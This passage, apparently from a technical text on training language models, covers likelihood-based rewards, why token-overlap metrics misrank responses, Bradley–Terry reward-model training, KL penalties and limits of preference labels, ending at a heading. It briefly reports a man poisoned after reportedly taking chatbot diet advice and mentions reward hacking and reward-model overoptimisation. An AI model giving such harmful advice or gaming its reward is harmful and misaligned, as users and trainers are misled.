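*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) compared several versions of this reward on two models with 3 billion parameters each. The logarithm was important for long answers. If the model gives each token of a 200-token reference a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. If better reasoning raises each token's probability to 0.6, the answer's probability rises to about 10⁻⁴⁴, which is still practically zero, so a reward equal to the plain probability barely changes. The log-probability rises from −139 to −102, which is a large enough difference to train on.

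On competition mathematics with checkable answers, the log-probability reward worked about as well as the usual 1-or-0 reward when the model always chose the most probable token. The Llama model solved 43.3% of the problems in one test set after training on log-probability and 42.7% after training on correctness. When it sampled tokens at random instead, these scores fell to 34.7% and 41.4%. Log-probability heavily penalises confident mistakes, so the model learns to leave some probability on many answers, and random sampling sometimes picks a wrong one.

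To study long answers without a checkable result, Kwiatkowski and colleagues used general instructions and mathematical proofs. Before training, the Llama model had a perplexity of 3.62 on held-out reference proofs. The log-probability reward and supervised fine-tuning both lowered this to 3.04, while the plain probability reward left it unchanged. The log-probability reward also shrank the average written reasoning from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting. Training with this reward directly raises the likelihood of the reference answer, as supervised fine-tuning does, so the two methods are almost the same once the reasoning is gone.

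The reasoning probably shrank because, before training, the models assigned a higher probability to the reference proof after short reasoning than after long reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried penalising short reasoning and keeping the model closer to its starting point. Both measures preserved the reasoning but made the reference answers less probable. They also tried training the model beforehand to predict reference answers that followed its own reasoning. This kept the reasoning at around 100 to 200 tokens but did not beat supervised fine-tuning. They note that an earlier study beat supervised fine-tuning with a related reward, after training about ten times as long.

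Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured only log-probability, perplexity and reasoning length on these long answers. Nobody rated the responses, so the tie with supervised fine-tuning in likelihood is little evidence about their quality. Reasoning that led to a different but equally valid proof could have earned a lower reward because it made the reference proof less probable.

Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, used the same kind of reward but judged it by a separate measure, the share of final answers that exactly matched the correct one. They trained the models on questions with known answers and tested them on 11 benchmarks. On mathematics and science, the likelihood reward and the 1-or-0 reward both gave an average accuracy of about 31.5%. On general knowledge and reasoning, the likelihood reward gave 36.4% and the 1-or-0 reward gave 34.6%.

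Their full method also adjusts the credit given to each reasoning token. It compares the token's probability when the prompt includes the correct answer with its probability under the starting model without the answer. This raised the averages to 34.0% and 37.0%, although more than half of the gain in mathematics and science came from a single benchmark, AMC23. Without limits on the adjustments, accuracy on the general benchmarks fell to 34.3%. Piao and Park warn that the adjustments may partly reflect wording, formatting or hints of the answer. Their results are good evidence that likelihood can replace an answer-checking program when a question has one short correct answer. The results do not cover essays or advice, where many answers can be good.

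Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested open-ended tasks in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*. They trained two Qwen2.5 base models on 10,000 prompts with reference answers written by GPT-4o-mini, using several different rewards. One was the probability that the model gave to the reference answer's tokens. The scores below are averages over five instruction-following benchmarks, several of which use an AI judge.

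| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| BLEU as reward | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Probability of the reference answer as reward | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 |

The likelihood reward scored slightly higher than supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts and slightly lower than the reward model, but gaps of about a point could be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues' method, which rewards key phrases and style features taken from the reference answers, scored highest, at 31.1 and 39.8. The best established method was plain likelihood training on ten times as many examples, which beat the reward model at both sizes.

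## The argument that quality is not a distance between texts

The failures of existing overlap scores leave open whether a better way of counting matching words would fix them. A more general argument concludes that any score of this kind must put some responses in the wrong order. It has three premises:

1. Responses that differ by only a token or two can differ greatly in quality.
2. Responses that share almost no tokens can be equally good.
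3. Quality depends on the prompt, the reader and facts about the world, which a reference answer need not contain.

A score that depends only on a response's distance from one reference answer, and falls as that distance grows, cannot always rank responses by quality.

### Why the conclusion follows

Suppose someone asks how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth, and the reference answer r is "About eight minutes". Response a is "About eight hours", which changes one word and is wrong. Response b is "Roughly 500 seconds", which shares no words with the reference and is right. Let d be the distance between two texts in tokens, s the score and q the quality. Then:

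d(a, r) < d(b, r), because a changes one word of the reference and b changes all of them

s(a) > s(b), because the score falls with distance

q(a) < q(b), because a is wrong and b is right

The score therefore ranks the wrong answer higher, as it did in the ibuprofen example. This holds however steeply the score falls and however the distance counts tokens, as long as a is closer to the reference than b. Premise 2 is also stronger than necessary, since b only has to be better than a, not as good as the reference.

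This proof doesn't use premise 3, but that premise supports a stronger conclusion. An overlap score is computed only from the response and the reference, so if two readers get the same response and evaluators use the same reference for both, the score is the same. When the response suits one reader and harms the other, no formula that uses only those two texts can give the correct score for both, whether or not it measures a distance. Evaluators could write a separate reference for each reader, but then they would need to know who is asking.

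The proof requires only one misordered pair, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. A score that made them rarely could still be useful. The proof also covers only distances that count tokens. If "distance" could mean anything, evaluators could define a response's distance from the best possible answer as the difference in quality between the two. That distance would order responses perfectly, but nobody could calculate it without measuring quality first.

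### Small edits and complete rewrites

Reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while paraphrasing it replaces most of the words. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured the overlap between two texts as the number of distinct tokens they share divided by the number that appear in either. Overlap with the original was about 0.72 for reversed instructions and about 0.06 for faithful rewrites. In one reversal, a rule to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness became a rule to administer it.

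These were complete rewrites, and many paraphrases keep more of the original wording. In a separately written set of examples, the overlap of faithful versions ranged from 0.06 to 0.79. Overlap is therefore an unreliable guide to whether two instructions agree, although it is not always misleading.

Jokes can also depend on a single word. For *President Vows to Cut &lt;Taxes&gt; Hair* (2019), editors made small changes to news headlines to make them funny, such as turning Wall Street into Sesame Street. *Reverse-Engineering Satire, or "Paper on Computational Humor Accepted Despite Making Serious Advances"* (2019) examined 254 pairs in which a satirical headline and a serious version differed by one phrase. The humour tended to be in noun phrases, and the last words often acted as a punchline. An overlap score gives those words no special weight. Jokes are a harder test for premise 2, because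 people disagree about whether two jokes are equally funny. But the proof only requires that some unrelated joke be better than a near-copy of the reference without the punchline, which is easy to accept.

Good responses can differ in content as well as wording. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) gives the example of a reference reply that asks when a break-in happened. Asking whether anything was stolen or anyone was hurt would be just as sensible.

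Nguyen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Reference-based Metrics Disprove Themselves in Question Generation*, tested how reference-based metrics score a second good response written by a person. The task was to write a question that fits a given passage and answer. They took 96 examples that already had a human-written question and asked new people to write another under the same instructions. They also had GPT-3.5 write sentences that were not questions but reused as many of the reference's key words as possible. The non-questions had an average ROUGE-L score of 0.40, while the new human questions had 0.34. Random questions on other topics had 0.10, so the score did reflect the topic. BLEU, BERTScore and two other reference-based metrics also scored the non-questions highest.

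Nguyen and colleagues designed the non-questions to get misleading scores, but another of their comparisons used only good questions. On 748 examples from a different dataset, people wrote one question freely, then another after seeing which words from the passage the dataset's original question had used. The average BLEU score rose from 12.8 to 27.4 because the writers had learned which words to use. A separate score, for which GPT-3.5 checked whether each question was natural, answerable and suitably complex, hardly changed (74.0 and 74.2 out of 100).

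### Prompts, readers and facts

A refusal such as "I can't help with that" is a good response to a request for advice on poisoning a neighbour's dog but a useless one to a request for a soup recipe. Its quality depends on the prompt, as premise 3 states. Overlap scores can handle this dependence, because evaluators write a reference for each prompt and the refusal shares few words with a soup recipe. Overlap may work fairly well for refusals, since many use stock phrases. But it fails badly when a response repeats the reference refusal and then gives the dangerous advice anyway, because ROUGE recall is still perfect.

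Differences between readers are harder to handle. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the question "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and alertness may satisfy most people but be unacceptable for someone with certain health conditions. In the same paper, GPT-4o classified 76% of 3,580 prompts from five collections used to test language models as open-ended, meaning that many detailed answers would be valid.

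Malaviya and colleagues then had people and AI models choose between responses from three pairs of language models, with and without details about the user. The AI raters changed their overall preference in all three pairs when they saw these details, even though the responses stayed the same. For example, they preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39% without the details, and GPT-4o to Gemini by 54% to 46% with them. Human raters changed their overall preference in two pairs, but only when the models had also seen the details and written new responses. This is good evidence that context affects judgements, but weaker evidence that it often reverses people's preferences between the same responses.

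In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) found that the same advice was rated much less safe when the rater had information about a highly vulnerable user. They collected health and financial advice from three leading models and had another model, o3, rate its safety from 1 to 7. The average was about 5 ("safe") when o3 had no information about the user. It fell to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when o3 had a profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with a chronic illness, heavy debts and little support. For users with few vulnerabilities, it stayed at 5 or 6. Nobody checked o3's ratings against a large set of human ones, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

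Polite and fluent advice can also be dangerous because of a fact that appears in neither the advice nor the reference answer. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a 60-year-old man arrived at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations after three months of eating sodium bromide that he had bought online. BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* reports that he had asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet and had replaced table salt, which is sodium chloride. His doctors could not verify the conversation, so we don't know what the chatbot wrote. But a statement that bromide can replace chloride might be reasonable for cleaning and dangerous for food. A reference answer that recommends eating less salt would not reveal the difference, because its writer would have no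 reason to mention bromide and could not list every harmful substitute.

### More reference answers

Since the proof assumes a single reference, one reply is to use many. *Evaluation of Question Generation Needs More References* (2023) proposes comparing a response y with each reference in turn and keeping the highest score:

s(y) = maxᵢ M(rᵢ, y)

Here M is a score such as BLEU or ROUGE-L, and a language model writes the extra references by rewording the original. If the references included every good response, each good response would match one exactly and no bad response would. The score would separate good from bad perfectly, so the argument does not rule out overlap with a complete set of references as a measure of quality.

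A complete set of references is realistic for the question about sunlight but not for a page of advice. If a response has 20 places where either of two wordings would work, it has 2²⁰ (more than a million) acceptable versions, even with the same content. When the set is incomplete, a bad response that differs from a reference by one word can score higher than a good response that doesn't resemble any reference.

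In practice, references may not need to cover everything, because good responses only have to be closer to some reference than bad ones. Nguyen and colleagues added reworded references and compared the scores with human ratings of question quality. The correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.34 for ROUGE-L, from 0.38 to 0.44 for BERTScore, and from 0.25 to 0.27 for BLEU. Their own score, which used GPT-3.5 and no reference, reached 0.68. Rewording may have helped so little because it adds new phrasings of a question but few new ideas. Chang and colleagues had much better results with five references that AI models wrote independently for each prompt.

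### Comparing meanings

Another reply is that embeddings measure distance in meaning, so "eight minutes" and "500 seconds" could be close together and "administer" and "withhold" far apart. Whether they are depends on the embedding model. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that a common definition of similarity is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation. Generic text can also score well on embedding-based metrics. In tests of programs that reconstruct language from brain recordings, *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) found that fixed outputs that did not depend on the recordings had fairly high BERTScores, although nearly all their words were wrong.

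Frias examined a working program that used embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same thing. It accepted any rewrite whose cosine similarity to the original was above 0.60. An instruction to administer a drug scored 0.96 against an instruction to withhold it. The program accepted all 15 faithful rewrites, but also all 56 edits that changed the meaning.

But some embeddings contained information about the reversal. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that kept the same share of the original's words, the two best embedding models gave the paraphrase the higher similarity in 79% to 90% of comparisons. This advantage disappeared when the reversals kept most of the original words and the paraphrases kept few, as often happens in ordinary writing. In 13 of 18 such tests, every reversal scored higher than every paraphrase. Frias also fitted a formula to correct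 for word overlap on one set of examples and tested it on two others. It was 75% accurate on one and 53% on the other, where guessing would give 50%. All of these sets were small, so better embeddings or corrections may well succeed.

Even a perfect measure of meaning would not measure quality. "Was anything stolen?" and "When was the break-in?" mean different things, and both are good replies. Two medicine labels can differ only in the dose, and one dose can be fatal. The premises therefore hold for meaning as well as for tokens, so a score that falls with distance in meaning from one reference will also rank some responses in the wrong order.

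### "Determined by" and "reducible to"

Reward models take only tokens as input, yet they can detect small edits that matter. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, raters improved summaries with minimal edits. The larger of two reward models scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which a separate group of people preferred it. When the edit instead swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the correct original higher 97.2% of the time. The text contained the information needed for these judgements, so an argument against token-level metrics need not count against reward models.

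Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), one set of properties supervenes on another if two things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. A forgery identical to the original painting down to the last molecule must have the same arrangement of colours. Similarly, the text and its context determine a response's quality, in the sense that two identical responses to the same prompt, for the same reader in the same circumstances, must be equally good.

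Reducing quality to an overlap score requires a much stronger claim, that the score alone is enough to tell which of two responses is better. If the reference answer is "About eight minutes", then "About nine minutes" and "About eight hours" each share two of its three words and get the same ROUGE-1 score, although the first is nearly right and the second is far off. A reward model receives the whole text, including the information the score discards, but it is not guaranteed to learn to use that information correctly.

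Premise 3 does limit reward models, since a reward model that is given only the prompt and response cannot use facts about the reader that appear in neither. Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could solve this problem by including more about themselves in their prompts. The researchers added as many as five details, chosen either because professionals considered them important or because users said they would be likely to mention them. Neither choice fully closed the gap between safety ratings made with and without the user's full profile.

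Sibley's *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) makes a similar argument about art. A painting may be delicate because of its pale colours and curving lines, so its delicacy depends on features that anyone can see. But a colour that makes one painting delicate may spoil another. Sibley's example resembles premises 1 and 2 because a failed painting in the manner of Degas may look more like a successful one than either looks like a successful Fragonard.

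Sibley went further than the argument about overlap. He held that no description of a painting's lines and colours, however full, can guarantee that the painting is delicate. Someone without taste could work out rules from examples and often judge correctly, but a slight change in the object might make those rules fail. Reward models also learn from examples and run a similar risk. Still, a score that is often right can be useful even if the model has no taste. Sibley also accepted that some features always count towards calling a person intelligent, and "helpful" may be closer to "intelligent" than to "delicate".

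Nobody has found a simple formula for good writing. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) studied what leads people to call AI-written text "slop", a word for low-quality output. Linear models, which add up weighted features of a text, could not fully reproduce people's judgements, and neither could language models acting as judges.

### What follows for likelihood

Likelihood involves no reference answer, so the proof does not apply to it directly, but a similar argument applies to likelihood under a model of typical text. Such a model estimates how often people would write a given response. If the question is how much of their brain people use, the model may assign a higher probability to "Ten percent" than to "Virtually all of it, though not all at once", because the myth is so common. Ranking responses by this likelihood would then put the false answer first.

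A more complicated rule than "more probable is better" might predict quality better. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) proposes that good text carries about as much information as human language does on average, where information is the negative logarithm of probability. This would explain the likelihood trap, and the paper reports preliminary support for the proposal in quality ratings of human and machine text across several tasks. But no rule based only on likelihood can separate a true response from an equally probable false one, as when two sentences differ only in a date the model is unsure about.

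Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, show that likelihood can even move in the opposite direction from a reward model's score. Let p be the original model and r(y) the reward for a response y. The ideal result of training on human feedback is a new model p₊ with:

log p₊(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

The number β sets how strongly the training favours the original model over the reward, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In a large sample of responses from p₊, the average of log p₊(y) is almost always close to a fixed value, much as the average of many dice rolls is close to 3.5. The averages of log p(y) and r(y)/β therefore have nearly the same sum in almost every large sample. If β is 2 and one sample's average reward is 4 points higher than another's, its average log-likelihood under the original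 model will be about 2 lower.

Tan and colleagues found this trade-off between reward and likelihood in openly available models as well as in artificial examples. The trade-off holds on average over large samples, so a single response can still have both a high reward and a high likelihood. Quality here means the reward model's score, which may be wrong.

These arguments count against using likelihood under a model of typical text to measure quality, but another model's likelihoods could in principle encode it. For example, one could give each response of limited length a probability that rises with its quality. In Tan and colleagues' formula, p₊ combines the reward with how typical the text is, and comparing p₊ with p separates the reward from typicality.

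## How a reward model is trained from comparisons

The reward r(y) in the last formula usually comes from a reward model.

### Collecting the choices

A program samples two or more responses to each prompt, and a rater picks the one they prefer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI took summaries of each Reddit post from several sources, including the current policy, the starting policy and the post's author. Before reading the post, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguous wording. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

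Some developers collect rankings because one ranking supplies many preference pairs. For InstructGPT, raters ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, fitting the training pairs at the expense of new ones. OpenAI fixed this by keeping all the pairs from each prompt in the same training step.

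Lambert points out that the preferred response is only better than the alternatives the rater saw, and that every response to a prompt may be wrong. Lambert also advises collecting comparisons between responses from the model being trained or a closely related model, because each model family has its own writing style.

### The scalar head

For each token, a language model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, which depends on that token and everything before it. The model's output layer turns the hidden state into a score for every token that could come next. To make a reward model, developers replace this layer with a scalar head, which computes a single number:

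r(x, y) = w · h

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, h is the hidden state at the last token of the response, and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The head uses the last token because only that hidden state can depend on the whole response. In OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter summary model, h contained 4,096 numbers, so the head was a tiny part of the network. The head's weights start random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network. The random start affected the results enough that OpenAI trained each reward model three to ten times and kept the version that did best on held-out comparisons.

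### The Bradley–Terry loss

Training requires a rule that connects scores to choices, usually the one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item i has a positive strength pᵢ, and a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). If one item is three times as strong as another, the judge therefore has a 75% chance of preferring it.

A network's output can be negative, so developers set the strength to e^r, where r is the score. Write y_w for the response the rater preferred and y_l for the other. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the preferred response's strength gives:

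P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number into a probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Suppose the preferred response scores 1.2 and the other scores −0.3. The difference is 1.5, so the model gives the rater's choice a probability of σ(1.5), or about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the rater had chosen the other response, the same scores would have given that choice a probability of 0.18 and a loss of 1.70.

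Training lowers the average loss over all the pairs. Each pair pushes the preferred response's score up and the other's down, in proportion to 1 − σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). This factor is 0.18 in the example. It would be 0.5 if the two scores were equal and 0.82 if they were swapped. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost no effect, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes as an implicit focus on hard examples.

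The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward. It adds that the Bradley–Terry model is an approximation, not a claim that human values really are single numbers. Even so, the procedure is still used. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training a 72-billion-parameter reward model this way, with the best results after a single pass through the pairs.

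### Why scores are relative

Adding 100 to both scores in the example gives 101.2 and 99.7. The difference is still 1.5, so the probability and the loss do not change. The same is true of any constant c:

(r(x, y_w) + c) − (r(x, y_l) + c) = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)

The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. The data therefore don't determine whether a poem that scores 2 is better than tax advice that scores 1. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports that its best reward model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 on one benchmark, and advises interpreting each score only alongside the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

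Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' scores determines the predicted probability that a rater will prefer one to the other. If one response scores 1.5 higher, the predicted odds that a rater will prefer it are e^1.5, or about 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.82. Doubling both scores would double the difference to 3 and raise the probability to 0.95.

Developers often fix the overall level of the scores for convenience. OpenAI shifted its scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and *ToolRM* (2025) describes adding a term to the loss that keeps scores centred on zero. Neither step makes scores comparable across prompts. This has little effect on reinforcement learning, because adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change which of them the policy should favour. But it matters when developers build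 a training set from the highest-scoring responses across all prompts. Lambert warns that this can favour easy prompts, but does not give the same warning about picking the best response to each prompt.

### Comparisons, ratings and written examples

If raters score each response from 1 to 5, one rater's 4 may be another's 3, and a rater's standards can shift during the day. Comparisons avoid this problem because the rater only has to put two responses in order. They can also reveal differences that a coarse scale hides. Wang and colleagues had raters score responses separately and then compare them. Raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

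Wang and colleagues found that reward models trained on ratings were about as accurate as those trained on comparisons. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score, their best model trained on ratings scored 93.0 and their best trained on comparisons scored 92.7. Training on ratings first and then on comparisons gave 93.7. Ratings also have a fixed meaning, since a predicted 4 stands for "perfectly helpful" on any prompt. This was one dataset with several raters per pair, and ratings may do worse when each response has only one rater. Still, the results suggest that comparisons are convenient but not necessary.

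The usual argument for collecting comparisons instead of more human-written example answers is that judging is easier than writing. Many people who could not write a good sonnet can tell which of two is better. Raters can also compare the model's own responses, so training can correct the mistakes it actually makes. In the summary experiment, raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons over the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times as large. Part of the advantage came from longer summaries, and ordinary Reddit users wrote the references, so a model could beat them without exceeding what a skilled writer can do.

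OpenAI spent thousands of hours of raters' time on the comparisons and could not afford to collect an equivalent set of high-quality demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show that an hour of judging improves a model more than an hour of writing. A rater may also need as much expertise to spot a subtle error in a legal argument as to write a sound argument. OpenAI left the problem of tasks that people cannot easily evaluate for future work.

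### From one score to many tokens

The trained reward model gives one score to a whole response, but the policy chooses one token at a time. In reinforcement learning, the program usually maximises this score minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the policy, and π_ref is the reference policy, usually the supervised model from which training started. The logarithm is positive when the response is more probable under the policy than under the reference policy. Its average over the policy's own responses is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so researchers call this the KL penalty, and β sets its strength.

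Because a response's likelihood is a product of token probabilities, the penalty splits into one term per token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual arrangement, in which each token receives its own share of the penalty and the last token also receives the reward model's score:

Rₜ = −β log [π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)/π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)], plus r(x, y) if yₜ is the last token

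Suppose the response to the question about sunlight is "About eight minutes", its score is 1.2 and β is 0.05. The policy gives "eight" a probability of 0.8, the reference policy gives it 0.4, and both give the other words the same probabilities. The penalty for "eight" is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. The three tokens therefore receive rewards of 0, −0.035 and 1.2, for a total of about 1.17.

The program still has to assign credit to each token. One method, REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline, samples several responses to the same prompt and subtracts from each one's reward the average reward of the others. If that average is 0.50 for "About eight minutes", the program raises the probability of all three tokens with a weight of 0.67. "About" gets as much credit as "minutes", although it contributed less. When the policy writes "About eight hours" and gets a low score, the program lowers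 the probability of those tokens. Over many samples, the changes to "About" and "eight" largely cancel, while "minutes" becomes more likely and "hours" less likely.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used for summaries and InstructGPT, assigns credit to individual tokens. It trains another network, the value function, to predict the reward still to come from an unfinished response. If the prediction jumps from 0.2 to 1.1 when "minutes" appears, that token receives most of the credit. This should speed up learning, but only if the predictions are accurate.

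Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model with REINFORCE and with PPO, using the same reward model. The REINFORCE version scored 85.0 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts with an AI judge, and the PPO version scored 58.6. REINFORCE also led 57.6 to 43.8 on a test that corrects for length. Wang and colleagues suspected that errors in PPO's value function caused the gap. This is only one comparison, but it shows that assigning credit more finely within a response doesn't always produce a better model.

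### Choosing the strength of the penalty

OpenAI used the KL penalty to discourage the policy from always producing the same kind of response, and to keep responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable.

In Tan and colleagues' formula, the ideal policy's odds of writing one response over another are the reference policy's odds multiplied by e^(d/β), where d is the difference between the two responses' scores. If two responses start out equally likely and score 1.2 and −0.3, then with β = 1 the odds become 4.5 to 1, so the policy writes the higher-scoring one 82% of the time when these are the only options. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that the same share of raters would prefer it. With β = 0.5 the odds are about 20 to 1, and with β = 0.05 they are about 10 trillion to 1.

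OpenAI set β to 0.05 for its summary models, but training stopped long before the policy became as extreme as the ideal policy for that value, so the length of training matters as well as β. Doubling every reward score has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving β, so a β that works with one reward model may be far too weak or strong with another whose scores are on a different scale.

According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, the first work to apply the method to language models adjusted β automatically, by at most 2% at a time, to keep the divergence near a target. Most developers later settled on a small fixed value. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that lowering β in stages worked better than keeping it fixed. Replacing the reference policy with the current policy at each stage worked better still, perhaps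 because it kept the policy near responses that had already proved good.

Many 2026 training recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents have no KL penalty. Lambert notes that rewards from an answer-checking program are much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models, so this trend is weak evidence about whether training on a reward model can do without the penalty.

Where the program applies the penalty also matters. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Comedy of Estimators* that subtracting the log ratio from the reward, as in the formula above, produces updates that are correct on average. Some programs instead add the log ratio to the training loss and differentiate it directly. The penalty's updates then average to zero, so it adds noise without pulling the policy towards the reference policy. When Shah and colleagues trained two models this way on mathematics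 problems, several runs became unstable. Training was stable when they added a different estimate of the divergence to the loss, one common in current programs, even though its updates were biased.

### Scores for unfinished responses

The scalar head can compute a number at any token, but the Bradley–Terry loss applies only at the last one, so nothing in training makes the earlier numbers a meaningful measure of how well a response is going. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested this on seven standard reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models picked the better of two responses 84% to 94% of the time when they scored complete responses, but 48% to 60% of the time when they scored only the first half of each, where guessing would give 50%.

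Nikulkov added two terms to the loss. One penalises the squared difference between the score at each earlier token and the final score:

Σₖ (r(x, y₁ … yₖ) − r(x, y))²

The squared-error term treats the final score as fixed and adjusts only the earlier scores. Average squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the mean, so the ideal score for an unfinished response is the average final score of all the ways it might continue. The other term penalises jumps in score between neighbouring tokens, since most tokens barely change a response's quality.

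With these terms, accuracy on half-responses rose to between 58% and 89%, while accuracy on complete responses changed by at most about half a point. The largest model reached 89%, so the first half of a response often contained enough information to predict the rater's choice, even though the standard model's score did not yet reflect it. In one example, a response listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers but wrote 10 instead of 8. The new model's score fell sharply at the error and partly recovered as the later numbers were correct. The standard model's scores fluctuated throughout the response.

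These scores serve the same purpose as PPO's value function, so Nikulkov used one network for both, which cut peak memory use by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. When a related set-up added a small trainable component to the shared network, an AI judge found the resulting language model about as good as one trained the usual way.

Despite the paper's title, an ordinary reward model becomes a value function only after this extra training. Even then, its predictions are approximate, and they depend on who writes the rest of the response, because a strong writer may still produce a good response from a poor opening. The method is also a weak substitute for labels on individual steps. On a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, Nikulkov's model scored 44.9 out of 100, while a much larger model trained on step-by-step labels scored 78.3.

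### What the comparisons leave out

The standard loss uses only which response the rater preferred. Raters often also report how strongly they prefer it, but many developers discard that information before training. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of two corrections, one that removes an obvious spelling mistake and one that removes dangerous medical advice. Nearly every rater would prefer the corrected version in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the improvements as equally large.

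Comparisons that record only which response is better, and not by how much, can lead developers to choose a worse model. Suppose model A corrects bad medical advice on one prompt, while model B makes small improvements to style on two others. B wins two comparisons out of three, although A's improvement matters far more. Whitfill and Slocum proved that no training method based only on such comparisons can always find the model that people would most prefer. Their theorem covers every possible set of preferences, so it doesn't show how often developers choose badly in practice.

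Whitfill and Slocum also asked five raters how much they would pay for the better response, and collected over 25,000 answers. Each pair took roughly 6–10% longer than with a plain choice. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. Some advantage was to be expected, since only the first model had trained on amounts. But Whitfill and Slocum also report better results on benchmarks such as Arena Hard.

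There are simpler ways to use strength of preference. Meta trained Llama 2's reward model with a margin m in the loss, −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m), which required a larger gap between the two scores for stronger preferences. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk. When Wang and colleagues compared methods, reward models trained with and without a margin both scored 91.5 on RewardBench. Multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference raised the score to 92.7.

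The label also leaves out the rater's reasons. If the preferred response is more accurate, more polite and longer, the label does not show which quality led the rater to choose it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the model has to infer this from patterns across many pairs, and may learn a superficial one such as length. Written reasons could help in principle, but they are hard to use. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to write the raters' explanations before giving a verdict, it scored 88.1, while the same kind of model trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0. They had fewer than 7,000 pairs, and the explanations had no fixed structure, so a larger or more consistently structured dataset might give a different result.

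Disagreement between raters is harder to recover, because most pairs in OpenAI's summary data had only one label. Suppose 70% of raters would prefer one response to another. Over many similar pairs, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This gap is the same whether everyone finds the responses nearly equal and 70% lean one way, or 70% strongly favour one response and 30% find it unacceptable. Single scores also cannot represent circular preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course lists circular preferences, changes over time, and sensitivity to how a question is framed among the known features of human preferences.

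Developers can collect several labels per pair, but many then combine them. In OpenAI's data, the majority choice of three raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. Wang and colleagues used three to five raters per pair and discarded pairs on which the raters disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference. Discarding these pairs raised a standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, from 0.49 to 0.88. Part of the rise came from removing the hardest cases, on which a reward model may most need guidance. OpenAI found that its raters' low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but that leaving them out made the reward model less accurate.

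## Helpfulness and harmlessness as targets of a reward model

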